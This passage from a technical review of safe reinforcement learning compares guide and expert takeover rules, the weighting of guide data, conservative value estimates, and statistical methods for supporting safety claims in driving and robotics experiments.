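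HACO had about 30 safety violations during training and SAC had about 2,760, a difference due mostly to HACO's shorter training. Per thousand steps, HACO had about 1 violation and SAC about 2.8. The per-step comparison probably understates how much the person helped, since SAC was a fairly competent driver for much of its longer run, while HACO was a beginner for most of its training.

Training on an hour of the person's own driving, about 36,000 steps, worked much less well. Behaviour cloning on these recordings succeeded in 1% of test episodes, and a method for learning from fixed data succeeded in 11%. Corrections were more useful than flawless demonstrations, as with DAgger, whose error bound depends on the states the learner visits.

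The learner succeeded 83% of the time when the person took over often and briefly, and 40% of the time when takeovers were rare and long. Short takeovers contain a larger share of recovery steps, which probably teach the learner the most. However, the test with long takeovers ran only once, with one person.

The 28% figure understates the human effort, because the person had to watch every step. Li and colleagues let participants rest for at least three hours after each session of nearly an hour. Their safety bound accounts for the person's lapses. If the chance of overlooking an unsafe action is at most κ per step, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps can rise by κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.001, this adds 0.1 to the bound.

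The learner also picked up the person's rescue habits. People usually slow a car down to get it out of trouble, so the trained learner drove slowly and often gave way at junctions.

### Does similarity to the guide limit the learner?

Having the guide take over whenever the learner picks an action the guide would be unlikely to choose can also block improvements. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner stuck behind a slow car. Each time the learner tries to overtake, the guide takes over, because it is cautious and would stay behind, so the training data never contains a completed overtaking manoeuvre.

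Xue and colleagues prove that under such a rule, the learner and guide together can earn only a limited amount more than the guide alone, because the learner keeps control only where it acts much like the guide. The formula is the same as SRATRL's bound, except that the KL divergence the threshold allows between the two policies replaces −log δ.

The theorem supports this conclusion less strongly than the overtaking example does. Like SRATRL's bound, the ceiling has no effect at γ = 0.99 unless the guide acts almost everywhere the two policies disagree, or the threshold allows hardly any disagreement. The ceiling also applies to the policy that collects the data. The learner could in principle end up better than that policy, but it would have to judge overtaking without having tried it.

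The experiments are more convincing. When Peng and colleagues replaced their expert with policies that succeeded in only 60% or 30% of episodes, training became less safe and the learners earned less reward. Xue and colleagues likewise found that EGPO's learner stayed near its guide's level when the guide was mediocre or poor.

Their alternative, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares expected rewards instead of actions. The guide takes over when

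V(s) − Q(s, a) > ε

where V(s) is the expected reward if the guide acts from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the learner takes its action first and the guide continues from there. (The rule averages Q over the actions the learner might choose.) SAILR makes the same comparison for the chance of failure. Suppose following the slow car is worth 50, and pulling out before handing the car to the guide is worth 49.5. With ε = 1.2, the value in the driving experiments, the learner may pull out. At the next step the rule makes a new comparison, so the learner can complete the manoeuvre as long as no single action loses more than 1.2.

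These small losses can add up, so the combination can earn up to ε/(1 − γ) less than the guide, which is 120 for ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99. If no step earned more than 1, no policy could earn more than 100, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The bound for the similarity rule is looser still because it grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

To make the rule account for safety, Xue and colleagues subtract w times the cost from the reward. The expected cost during training is then at most

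guide's cost + ε/(w(1 − γ)) + (reward earned above the guide's)/w

The last term brings back the problem of choosing a fine. With w = 1, a learner that earns 30 more reward than the guide can also cause 30 more collisions without violating the bound.

In MetaDrive, TS2C's learner reached about the same reward within 200,000 steps whether its guide was good, mediocre or poor. It also had a lower training cost than EGPO. In another test, EGPO did very badly with a guide that chose its actions less randomly than usual, because few of the learner's actions were likely enough under that guide's policy to pass. EGPO did better than TS2C only in a pendulum task with a single control, where small adjustments to the guide's actions were enough.

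TS2C needs a reward signal and 50,000 warm-up steps. During the warm-up, the guide drives with random noise added to its actions while ten networks learn to estimate its values. This noise may make the guide much less safe. The guide also takes over when the networks disagree too much. Xue and colleagues chose the thresholds so that the guide acts on fewer than 5% of steps after the warm-up.

### Corrections that come too late

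A takeover helps only if the expert can still prevent the accident. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) studied collisions by SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, in the CARLA simulator. For the moments before each collision, it calculated where the plans of PDM-Lite, an expert program with access to the positions of surrounding vehicles, would lead. Of the expert's plans from the last second, 45% still ended in a predicted collision, compared with 28% of those from the last two seconds.

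PDM-Lite mostly responds to danger by braking hard on its planned route, which doesn't help a car that has to swerve. The calculation is also pessimistic, because it enlarges the vehicles slightly and assumes other drivers don't react. In later runs, when the program found no safe plan and braked, nearly four in five cases ended without a collision. The true share of hopeless plans is therefore probably below 45%, though still large enough to matter.

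Zhong and colleagues let the expert consider shifting its path sideways by up to three metres and slowing down at junctions instead of stopping. They also hid vehicles outside the learner's camera view from the expert, because a learner can't copy a reaction to something it can't see. With these changes, the share of plans with a predicted collision in the last second fell from 45% to 31%.

They changed the timing as well. The learner keeps control as long as hard braking would still avoid a collision, and the expert takes over when braking is no longer enough but another manoeuvre would work. If no safe manoeuvre exists, the car brakes. To compare this rule with others, Zhong and colleagues checked when each would first have raised an alarm in 276 recorded drives that ended in a collision and 699 that did not:

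| Trigger | First alarm in the last two seconds before a collision | First alarm earlier | No alarm | Alarm in a drive without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner steers differently from the expert | 39 | 235 | 2 | 618 |
| Expert brakes and the learner does not | 14 | 259 | 3 | 660 |
| Collision predicted if nobody changes speed or direction | 138 | 133 | 5 | 416 |
| Braking is no longer enough | 180 | 40 | 56 | 204 |

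Disagreement with the expert was a poor sign of danger, since it raised an alarm in about nine out of ten drives that ended safely. But the new trigger missed 56 collisions, so a real car would need another safeguard. The trigger also leaves little time to act. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the share of collisions with the vehicle concerned from 11% to 28%, while taking over earlier brought no clear benefit. A person would probably take longer than 0.3 seconds to react, so someone supervising a real car should intervene earlier than the trigger does.

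After SimLingo imitated the corrected plans, its success rate rose from 67% to 73% on a standard test and from 55% to 63% in unfamiliar situations. Leaving out the data collected with the new timing lowered the result on the standard test by 7.7 percentage points. However, about half of the new training data came from takeovers after a collision or traffic violation, and collecting data this way is acceptable only in a simulator.

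### Letting the learner ask for help

Watching a learner throughout takes a lot of a person's attention, so some methods let the learner call for help instead. ThriftyDAgger and similar methods base these calls partly on the learner's uncertainty. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows how this can fail. In one drive, the car ahead suddenly turned right, and the learner's uncertainty stayed low although the expert would have stepped in. Later, the learner's uncertainty was high on a curve it could handle.

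A method called AIM trains a network to predict when the expert would intervene. After two supervised episodes, training pushes the network's output towards −1 for the expert's actions and towards +1 for learner actions that differ clearly from them. It also carries these values back to earlier steps, so the learner can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Once the expert takes over, it drives until the two policies propose similar actions again.

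With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM's learner succeeded in 82% of test drives, against 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. The best method with constant supervision reached 62%, but it used up its 2,000 steps much sooner, because every step the expert watched counted toward the total. AIM trained for 7,700 steps in all, about 5,800 of them without the expert. The expert therefore has less to watch, but nobody is there to prevent an accident that the network fails to predict. The expert in these tests was a trained policy assumed to be correct, so the tests don't show how AIM would work with a tired or mistaken person.

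Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, measured the human effort involved in training a real robot arm. They started from HiL-SERL, a method in which the robot practises by itself and a person corrects it with a hand-held controller. Across five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the person was in control for 34.3% of the steps. They attribute most of this effort to attempts that were safe but had stopped making progress.

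UniIntervene detects such attempts from an estimate V, between 0 and 1, of how close the robot is to finishing. It adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate and multiplies the sum by 1 − V. If V is expected to rise by 0.02 per step but has stayed at 0.3 for ten steps, the shortfall is 0.2 and the result is 0.14, ignoring a discount for older steps. When the result is high enough, a recovery policy takes over and steers the robot towards a promising state from an earlier rescue.

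| Method | Success after training | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 20 demonstrations per task | 54% | none during practice |
| HiL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HiL-SERL with a failure predictor | 77% | 24.6% |
| HiL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The success rates come from 100 test attempts per method, so the gain from 81% to 88% is seven more successes. The fall in human control is more substantial, although the figure probably excludes the effort that went into the earlier rescues used to train the recovery policy. UniIntervene also can't be relied on for safety, because a robot can make good progress towards its goal while moving towards a collision. Deng and colleagues still want a person available for rare or unsafe failures.

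Human corrections can be faulty. *ROVE* (2026) reports that when people take over humanoid robots, the recordings contain awkward movements caused by the switch of control as well as real recoveries. *BEE* (2026) finds that corrections are reliable for some directions of movement and variable for others. It therefore predicts how a person would correct each action, and how consistently, and uses that prediction to constrain the learner rather than giving it a movement to copy. Its average success rate across three real tasks and one simulated task was 91.2%, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. It also needed the least human intervention on every real task.

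### Choosing a rule for the expert at hand

| Rule | What the expert must provide | Learner's share of the steps | Main risk with an imperfect expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | A probability for any action the learner proposes | Depends on how closely it drives like the expert | Blocks better driving |
| HACO | A person's constant attention | 72% | Missed dangers and overcautious habits |
| TS2C | Steps from which to estimate its values, plus a reward signal | Over 95% after the warm-up | Wrong estimates allow bad actions |
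| RoG-DAgger | A plan that a program can check in advance | All steps until braking is no longer enough | No manoeuvre that avoids the crash |
| AIM | Two supervised episodes, then help on request | About 75% | The learner copies its mistakes |

EGPO's rule is reasonable if the expert already does the task well and the learner only has to match it. But safe exploration usually starts with a cautious, unskilled guide, and the rule is a bad choice for such a guide because it takes control away from the learner wherever the learner has found something better.

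TS2C gives the learner more freedom, but its poor guides were policies from early in training, not policies that act safely without pursuing the task. If a guide is good only at avoiding harm, the designer should compare only expected costs, as SAILR does, so that a higher reward can't offset a collision.

Whichever rule they choose, designers with a simulator can first test whether the guide can rescue the learner at all. They can let a beginner crash in the simulator, replay each run with the guide taking over one or two seconds before the crash, and count how many crashes it prevents. If the guide often fails with one second left but rarely with two, it has to take over earlier, even though the learner then collects fewer samples of its own.

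## Training on data from two policies

Every handover rule produces steps from both policies, and the learner has to train on the mixture. Yang and colleagues warn that value estimates can diverge if most of the data comes from a guide that behaves very differently from the learner. To counter this, SaGui and SRATRL weight each guide step, control how many guide steps go into each update, and reward the learner for acting like the guide while the learner is still unsafe.

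### Weighting the guide's steps

SaGui multiplies the training error on each step by

weight = min(max(p/q, 0.1), 2)

where p is the learner's probability of the recorded action and q is the behaviour policy's. This is the importance ratio for one step, clipped so that it stays between 0.1 and 2. For the learner's own steps, SaGui sets the weight to 1.

Suppose the robot is in front of the narrow gap again. The guide drives through with probability 0.1 and the learner with probability 0.5. If the guide drives through, the ratio is 5, and SaGui clips it to 2. The ratio for driving round is 0.56, which needs no clipping.

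| | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a step through the gap | 5 | 2 |
| Weight of a step round it | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Variance of the weights | 1.78 | 0.19 |
| Effective sample size of 1,000 guide steps | 360 | 720 |
| Share of the total weight on driving through | 50% | 29% |

Clipping cuts the variance by a factor of nine and doubles the effective sample size. But the weighted data then matches a learner that drives through 29% of the time instead of 50%. If driving through is worth 4 and driving round is worth 10, the learner's true average is 7, but the clipped weights give 8.3. Collecting more guide steps doesn't remove this error.

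The error does less damage in SaGui than in this calculation, because SaGui estimates a separate value for each action. The value of driving through doesn't depend on how often the learner does it. The weight only determines how closely the network fits that step when it can't fit every step well. The lower limit of 0.1 lets guide actions keep some influence even when the learner has almost stopped taking them.

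SRATRL uses the same kind of clipped ratio, called a compatibility weight. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* describes it as a weighting factor "rather than as an unbiased importance-sampling correction". The same description fits SaGui's weight, because even an unclipped one-step ratio doesn't correct for the difference between the states the guide visits and those the learner would visit.

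The pseudocode for both methods also computes the weight when the guide acts and stores it with the step. If the learner's probability of driving through was 0.05 then, the stored weight is 0.5. Once the learner prefers the gap and its probability of driving through has risen to 0.5, the weight should be 2, but the stored weight is still 0.5. A designer can avoid this by storing the guide's probability instead and recalculating the weight at each update.

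### How much of each batch comes from the guide

Each update uses a batch, a small random sample of stored steps. SaGui keeps the guide's steps and the learner's steps in separate buffers, and on average 25% of each batch comes from the guide's buffer.

The effect of this fixed share changes during training. When the learner has a 1% chance of an unsafe event per step, it acts for about 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, and the guide supplies the other 90% of the new data. With SaGui's shares, training then uses each of the learner's new steps 27 times as often as each of the guide's. When the chance has fallen to 0.01%, the guide acts on only about 5% of steps, and training uses each of the guide's new steps nearly seven times as often as each of the learner's. The fixed share therefore favours the learner's samples when they are scarce, but overuses the guide's at the end of training.

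SRATRL ties the guide's share of the batch to the takeover rate, so that share shrinks as the learner needs less help. Early in training, however, the guide acts most, and its steps could leave little room in the batch for the learner's. The passive Atari networks caught up completely only when half of their data was their own, so capping the guide's share at about half would be sensible, however often the guide takes over.

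Earlier work on learning from recordings arrived at very different shares of demonstration data. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) collected 100 human demonstrations for each of eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. In one task, the player has to knock a ball off a stand with a bat and use the ball to open a door. Without demonstrations, their learner earned no reward on any task in at least ten billion steps. With them, their method, R2D3, learned six of the eight tasks. Drawing 1/256 of the training sequences from demonstrations worked best on four of those six, and the share made little difference on the other two. Each batch held 32 sequences, so a share of 1/256 meant one demonstration sequence every eight batches on average.

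Such a small share was enough because the demonstrations mainly influenced where the learner explored. In a block-pushing task, the learner was moving the blocks long before it could solve the task, while a learner without demonstrations wandered around the room.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, instead drew half of every batch from recordings and half from the learner's own steps. Their method, RLPD, matched or beat the best earlier methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. The exact share mattered little, although cutting the recorded share to a quarter slightly improved the final result on one walking task and made learning slower and less consistent on tasks with rare rewards.

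Keeping the two kinds of data in separate buffers mattered more. When Ball and colleagues put a large set of mediocre recordings into the learner's own buffer, the learner improved quickly at first and then struggled. With a million recorded steps and 10,000 of the learner's own, only about 1% of the samples from a shared buffer would be the learner's own, compared with 50% when drawing equally from separate buffers.

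The two results are compatible because R2D3's runs were far longer than RLPD's. R2D3's learners collected billions of steps, so if half of their training data had come from demonstrations, they would have trained on the same 100 demonstrations over and over. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that larger shares of demonstrations led to overfitting. But neither paper's share transfers directly to safe exploration, where the guide keeps adding new steps and may not be good at the task.

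*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses even shares of offline and online data when it builds on RLPD. Otherwise it uses balanced replay, which favours recorded steps similar to what the learner currently does. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that sampling at random from each half ignores how useful individual steps are, so it selects steps actively.

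*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) increases the share of guide steps in each training batch as the robot gets into more danger, so that the learner trains on recoveries when it most needs them. The guide is a controller based on a physical model. It takes over shortly before the robot reaches the edge of the safe region and hands back control once the robot is well inside again. A danger score V is 0 at the centre of the safe region and reaches 1 near its edge. In the paper's simplest example, the number of guide steps in a batch is the batch size times V, rounded up. With batches of five steps, V = 0.5 gives three guide steps and V = 1 gives five.

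Mao and colleagues tested this in a simulated pole-balancing task in which dangerous situations were rare. A learner trained with the changing share was much safer in them than one trained from a single buffer. In a separate test, a learner that received none of the guide's steps learned more slowly and earned less reward, so both the guide's data and its interventions were useful. However, as with SaGui after an unsafe event, the learner never tests its own actions near the edge of the safe region.

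### A pull towards the guide

The third tool changes the reward. SaGui and SRATRL both train the learner on

r + β log g(a | s)

where r is the task reward and g(a | s) is the guide's probability of taking the learner's action a in state s. The coefficient β is the safety multiplier, the same adjustable fine that keeps the learner's estimated cost within the limit.

At the gap, the guide drives round with probability 0.9 and through with probability 0.1, so the logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30. If β is 2, driving through has to be worth at least 4.4 more than driving round before the learner prefers it. When β has fallen to 0.1, a difference of 0.22 is enough. The learner therefore stays close to the guide while it is unsafe and is almost free to follow the task reward once it is safe.

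Yang and colleagues derive this term from a penalty on the KL divergence between the two policies. With p(a | s) as the learner's probability, the penalty adds β log(g/p) to the reward. Their base algorithm also adds −α log p, a bonus for varied behaviour. Together these make

β log g − (α + β) log p

so the first part pulls the learner towards the guide, and the second gives it a larger bonus for varied behaviour.

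The guide has to behave somewhat randomly for this to work well. If it takes an action only once in a million times, the penalty at β = 2 is almost 28, which could rule out a safe action. SaGui's guide is suitable because it earned a bonus for varied actions during its own training.

The pull may also not fade completely. If the best permitted policy lies exactly at the cost limit, β has to stay above zero to keep the learner from exceeding that limit. The pull then continues to penalize the learner for departing from the guide, even where the departure is harmless. If β levels off, a designer could fade out the pull separately and keep the fine.

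In the room with one hazard, Yang and colleagues compared the adaptive pull with a pull of fixed weight and one whose weight decreased linearly. All three were about equally safe during training, but learners with the fixed or decreasing weight took longer to reach a high reward. Tying the pull to β therefore sped up learning, at least in this easy room. The pull itself may matter more for the safety of the final policy. Expert Guided Policy Optimization, which had no such pull, failed to produce a learner that was safe on its own, although other differences between the two methods may also have contributed.

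### What each tool contributes

SRATRL's experiments removed the tools separately and together. In medium traffic, the final learners performed as follows without the guide:

| Takeover threshold | Pull towards guide | Compatibility weight | Reward | Cost | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Yes | Yes | 47.3 | 0.11 | 1% |
| Moving | No | Yes | 47.2 | 0.19 | 2% |
| Moving | Yes | No | 47.0 | 0.14 | 5% |
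| Fixed | Yes | Yes | 47.0 | 0.28 | 6% |
| Fixed | No | Yes | 41.8 | 0.44 | 21% |
| Fixed | No | No | 37.3 | 0.75 | 39% |

Removing one tool has little effect on reward, because the others partly make up for it. With the moving threshold, removing the pull raised the crash rate from 1% to 2%, which could be chance. With the fixed setting, it raised the rate from 6% to 21%. When the weight was the only tool left, it cut the crash rate from 39% to 21%. A designer who uses a simple handover rule therefore has more reason to add both the pull and the weight.

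The table omits the replay share because no experiment varied it alone. Yang and colleagues didn't test their weights or shares separately either. The evidence on replay shares in safe exploration comes mainly from Real-DRL's pole-balancing test and from work without a cost limit.

### Starting from values that are too low

A designer who has recordings of the guide can train the learner on them before it acts. Many methods deliberately estimate values low to avoid overestimating actions the guide never tried. These low estimates can cause a problem when the learner takes control.

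Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, studied it in conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds this term to the usual training error:

α × (average Q of the learner's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

Here α sets the strength of the caution. Minimising the term lowers the values of actions the learner would choose and raises the values of actions in the recordings. But the values can end up far too low overall. Suppose driving round the hazards is worth 10, but the learner estimates it at 3. Once it starts to act, it tries the gap and finds that it is worth 4, so it abandons the better route. In one of their tests, CQL's success rate fell when the learner began to act, and recovered only as its values rose to a realistic level.

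The repair, Cal-QL, takes one line of code. In the first average, it replaces Q(s, a) with

max(Q(s, a), V(s))

where V(s) is the reward that the recorded policy went on to earn from state s. Once the estimate falls below V(s), the maximum no longer depends on it, and the downward push stops. In the example V(s) is 10, so the estimate for the good route should stay near 10, and a result of 4 in the gap can't compete with it.

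Across 11 simulated robot tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 once the learner could act, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. Average regret, where 1 is the worst possible, was 0.22 for Cal-QL and 0.41 for CQL. Cal-QL's advantage was largest with narrow data. When every recording followed the same route through a maze, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's didn't drop. With varied recordings of the same maze, the two did about equally well.

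A cautious guide's recordings tend to be narrow, so Cal-QL should suit them. But it protects less when the guide does poorly in the new task. If the guide earns 2 there, V(s) is 2, and an action worth 4 can still displace one worth 10. Nakamoto and colleagues also didn't test recordings from a different task, which a guide like SaGui's would supply.

Later methods correct or replace the old estimates. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards the value estimate. The learner first copies the recorded actions, then trains a new value network on the recordings for about 0.5% of all training steps before it starts to act. Across eight groups of simulated robot-arm tasks, this generally matched or beat the usual approach. In one group of puzzles, it raised one algorithm's success rate from below 40% to about 70%.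 Li and colleagues contrast it with two methods from 2025. WSRL keeps the old value network and corrects it with new steps only, while *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* trains a second network on old and new steps and gradually combines the two networks. Unlike a warm-up on recordings, the warm-up in both methods needs new steps, which could be a risk on a real robot.

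None of these tests had a cost limit. Starting with a new network is more dangerous when estimating cost, because if the network underestimates the cost of an action, the learner may take it and cause an accident. Methods for learning safely from recordings therefore estimate cost on the high side. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost networks and adds k times the standard deviation of their estimates to the average, although this leaves fewer policies to choose from. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions and lowers their estimated reward.

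When a learner trains with a guide, a high cost estimate can keep it from ever becoming independent. Suppose the limit is 5, the learner's true cost is 4, and the networks average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. With k = 2, the estimate is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6, which is over the limit. SaGui updates β from the estimated cost, so β would keep rising even though the learner is already safe. The stronger pull would keep the learner close to the guide, so the uncertainty would persist, as it can when SOOPER's margin is too large. A similar remedy applies, in which the designer lowers k in small steps as long as measured costs stay below the estimates.

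## Checking whether the guide is used too much or too little

A perfect safety record during training doesn't tell the designer whether the learner can manage without its guide. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. A safety filter replaced each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and the learner paid a penalty that grew with the size of the correction. Four versions differed only in the weight of this penalty:

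| Weight of the penalty | Training steps outside the limits | Return with the filter (at most 250) | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

All four learners had almost the same safety record in training and similar returns with the filter on. With the filter off, the first two could barely follow the path. The other two flew about as well as before but still broke the limits, so a good return without the guide doesn't prove safety either.

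### Testing the learner alone

The first check is to freeze the learner's policy at regular intervals and test it without the guide, recording its reward and cost separately from those of the learner-guide mixture. Yang and colleagues plotted reward and cost for both. EGPO's mixture stayed safe throughout training, but its learner never became safe alone, which the mixture's curves would not have shown. With SaGui's cost trigger, the mixture stayed safe and the learner also became safe alone.

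Testing without the guide risks accidents on a real robot, so the designer can run the test in a simulator first. On the real robot, the guide can stand by, and every episode in which it has to step in counts as a failure.

If the guide will stay in place after training, the mixture is the right thing to test. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained behind a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety rules, as long as the filter stays on. Adding a filter only after training is riskier. In the drone experiment, learners trained without a filter or a penalty scored 222 on their own and 200 when the filter was added.

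### Measuring what the guide saved

The next check compares the guided learner with one that started from scratch, or with one that had a different guide. Yang and colleagues define four measures for this. In the examples below, the cost limit is 25:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety jump-start | How much closer to the limit the cost is in the first episodes | 35 instead of 80, a gain of 45 |
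| Time to safety | Steps saved before the cost is within the limit | 0.5 million instead of 2 million, a saving of 1.5 million |
| Return jump-start | Extra reward in the first episodes | 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3 |
| Time to optimum | Steps saved before the reward reaches its best level | 3 million instead of 5 million, a saving of 2 million |

If the guided cost starts at 10, the safety jump-start is 55 rather than 70, because the measure doesn't count reductions in cost below the limit. Yang and colleagues use the two return measures only to compare methods that both stay safe.

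A guide that never hands over control gets the best possible score on both safety measures. The failure appears only in the time to optimum, because the learner never reaches the optimum. The designer therefore needs all four measures, and should calculate the time to optimum from tests in which the learner acts without the guide.

These measures can miss what happens in the middle of training. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of fast simulated test environments, adds a measure called cumulative violation. It is the average amount by which the cost exceeds the limit during training, divided by the limit. Episodes below the limit count as zero, so later caution can't cancel an early excess. The earlier run with 150 unsafe steps in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 11 in each of the other 9,000 meets a limit of 25 on average, but its cumulative violation is 0.1 × 125/25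 = 0.5.

In one CRAX task, a humanoid robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked went over the cost limit during training, although all four ended within it. None used a guide, but tracking cost during training also works for a mixture of guide and learner.

The names of such measures vary. In *CSPO* (2026), "time to safety" is how long a method takes to recover after a violation begins. The paper's violation frequency excludes the first 30% of training, so it would be a poor way to judge a guide, which matters most at the start.

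### Reading the takeover rate

The takeover rate should fall as the learner improves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) gives an example with a drifting car. At first the filter changed the learner's planned path heavily and episodes still ended early. Later it made fewer corrections and episodes lasted longer.

A falling rate can also be misleading, so the designer should plot it beside the learner's own reward and cost. Reward can't stand in for cost. In a grid world in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unprotected learner reached a reasonable reward but went on breaking the safety rule throughout training. Four patterns suggest that something is wrong:

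| Takeovers | Other signs | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stay frequent | The learner's own reward stalls | Too much guide |
| Rare at the start | The mixture's cost peaks early, then falls | Too little guide |
| Fall while the threshold rises | The learner's own cost hardly improves | A looser threshold, not a safer learner |
| Stay frequent or increase | The mixture earns a high reward, but the learner fails alone | The learner seeks takeovers |

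In the highway experiments of *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, EGPO showed some signs of relying too much on its guide. Its expert took over more often than SRATRL's guide throughout training, and its cost barely changed. But frequent intervention doesn't always slow learning. Drones that trained with the filter and started every episode from a safe state reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than drones with neither. Before blaming the guide, the designer should train a learner without one in a simulator. If that learner stalls too, something other than the guide is the problem. If it improves, the designer can raise the takeover threshold in small steps, or return control to the learner once the danger has passed, as long as the mixture's cost stays within the limit.

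**Too little guide.** The learner's own cost normally peaks early, so the mixture's cost is the one to watch. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the point in training by which 90% of all violations had occurred. If violations came at a steady rate, this point would be 90% of the way through training, so a figure of 20% would indicate an early burst. The figure doesn't measure how many violations there were, so the total should be reported too. The remedy for too little guide is to start with a lower threshold or a larger safety margin and relax it as the learner's tested cost falls. If most of the cost comes after the guide takes over, more takeovers may not help, because the guide is either receiving control too late or not safe in the states it receives.

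Takeovers can become less frequent because the threshold has risen, even if the learner has hardly improved. This can happen with SRATRL's rule, which raises the threshold whenever takeovers are rare. To detect it, the designer can record how often the cost exceeds the original threshold. Suppose the threshold has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 and takeovers have fallen from 40% of episodes to 10%. If the cost still exceeds 0.2 in 38% of episodes, the learner has hardly improved. The designer should return to the last threshold at which the learner passed its solo tests, and use those tests to decide when to raise it again.

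If the learner seeks takeovers, the designer can penalize them, as Li and colleagues do, or end the training episode at the handover, as Wagener and colleagues do. The drone results suggest increasing the penalty only until the learner does as well alone as with the guide. Raising the penalty weight from 10 to 100 reduced the drone's return by about 4%.

### How many episodes a safety claim needs

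Once the learner seems ready, the designer needs enough test episodes to support a claim about its safety. If the chance of failure in each episode is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n. For example, if the learner completes 300 episodes without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%.

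If a policy fails once in 100 episodes, the two-sided 95% interval for its true failure rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If another policy fails three times in 100, its interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so a designer can't tell from these results which policy is safer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates of 1% and 3%, the designer would need roughly 770 episodes for each policy.

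| Failures seen | Episodes needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because testing until the result looks good makes the bound invalid. The episodes must also be independent, come from the conditions in which the robot will work, and use one frozen policy. Three hundred safe training episodes don't qualify, because the learner was changing and the guide was helping.

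A claim about a training method also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If ten learners are each tested for 100 episodes, and one fails ten times while the others never fail, the overall failure rate is 1%, but that learner's rate is 10%. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their methods 20 times on eight tasks. With two runs, the 95% margin of error averaged about 90% of the score. It fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five, then shrank slowly. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower margin than all 20 did, because the first three scores happened to be close.

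Small differences can easily be noise, even with many episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared a standard constrained algorithm with a version that also used a vision–language model. Each had six training runs, with 200 test episodes per run. The catastrophe rate was 13.2% for the standard algorithm and 12.7% for the version with the vision–language model, but the standard algorithm did better in two of the six pairs of runs.

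Testing is impractical for very rare failures. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure, so such a claim has to rest partly on proof. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) allows only actions after which a backup policy can still bring the robot to a region known to be safe. The paper proves that the resulting policy is safe, assuming the designer knows the robot's physics exactly. On a real robot, the tests would then have to check that assumption.

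### What makes a published comparison unfair

A designer who relies on published results should check whether they count the guide's training. Yang and colleagues leave it out. If a guide takes 3 million steps to train and saves 1 million on each task, it saves steps overall only from the fourth task onwards. Accidents during the guide's training should count too, unless it was trained in a simulator.

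The methods being compared may also have had different help. EGPO's expert was trained on the actual task, which gave EGPO an advantage in reward over SaGui during training. But Yang and colleagues had removed the limit on expert takeovers that EGPO's learner needed to drive alone. This change may partly explain why the EGPO learner was unsafe, so the result is weaker evidence against the original method than it seems.

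Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. In a CRAX task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues changed one general setting that limits how far each update can move the policy. Three methods that had earned rewards between 25 and 34 then earned about 81, overtaking a method that had beaten them.

A low average number of unsafe steps can hide a few very unsafe episodes. If 95 episodes have no unsafe steps and five have 400 each, the average is 20, which meets a limit of 25. For safety-critical tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends also reporting the worst case and the average over the worst share of episodes, which is 400 for the worst 5% in this example.

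Some test environments are too easy to show that a method is safe. On the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, even an algorithm that ignored cost ended within the limit, so staying within it there is weak evidence that the other methods are safe. A comparison should include such an algorithm to check that the limit makes a difference.

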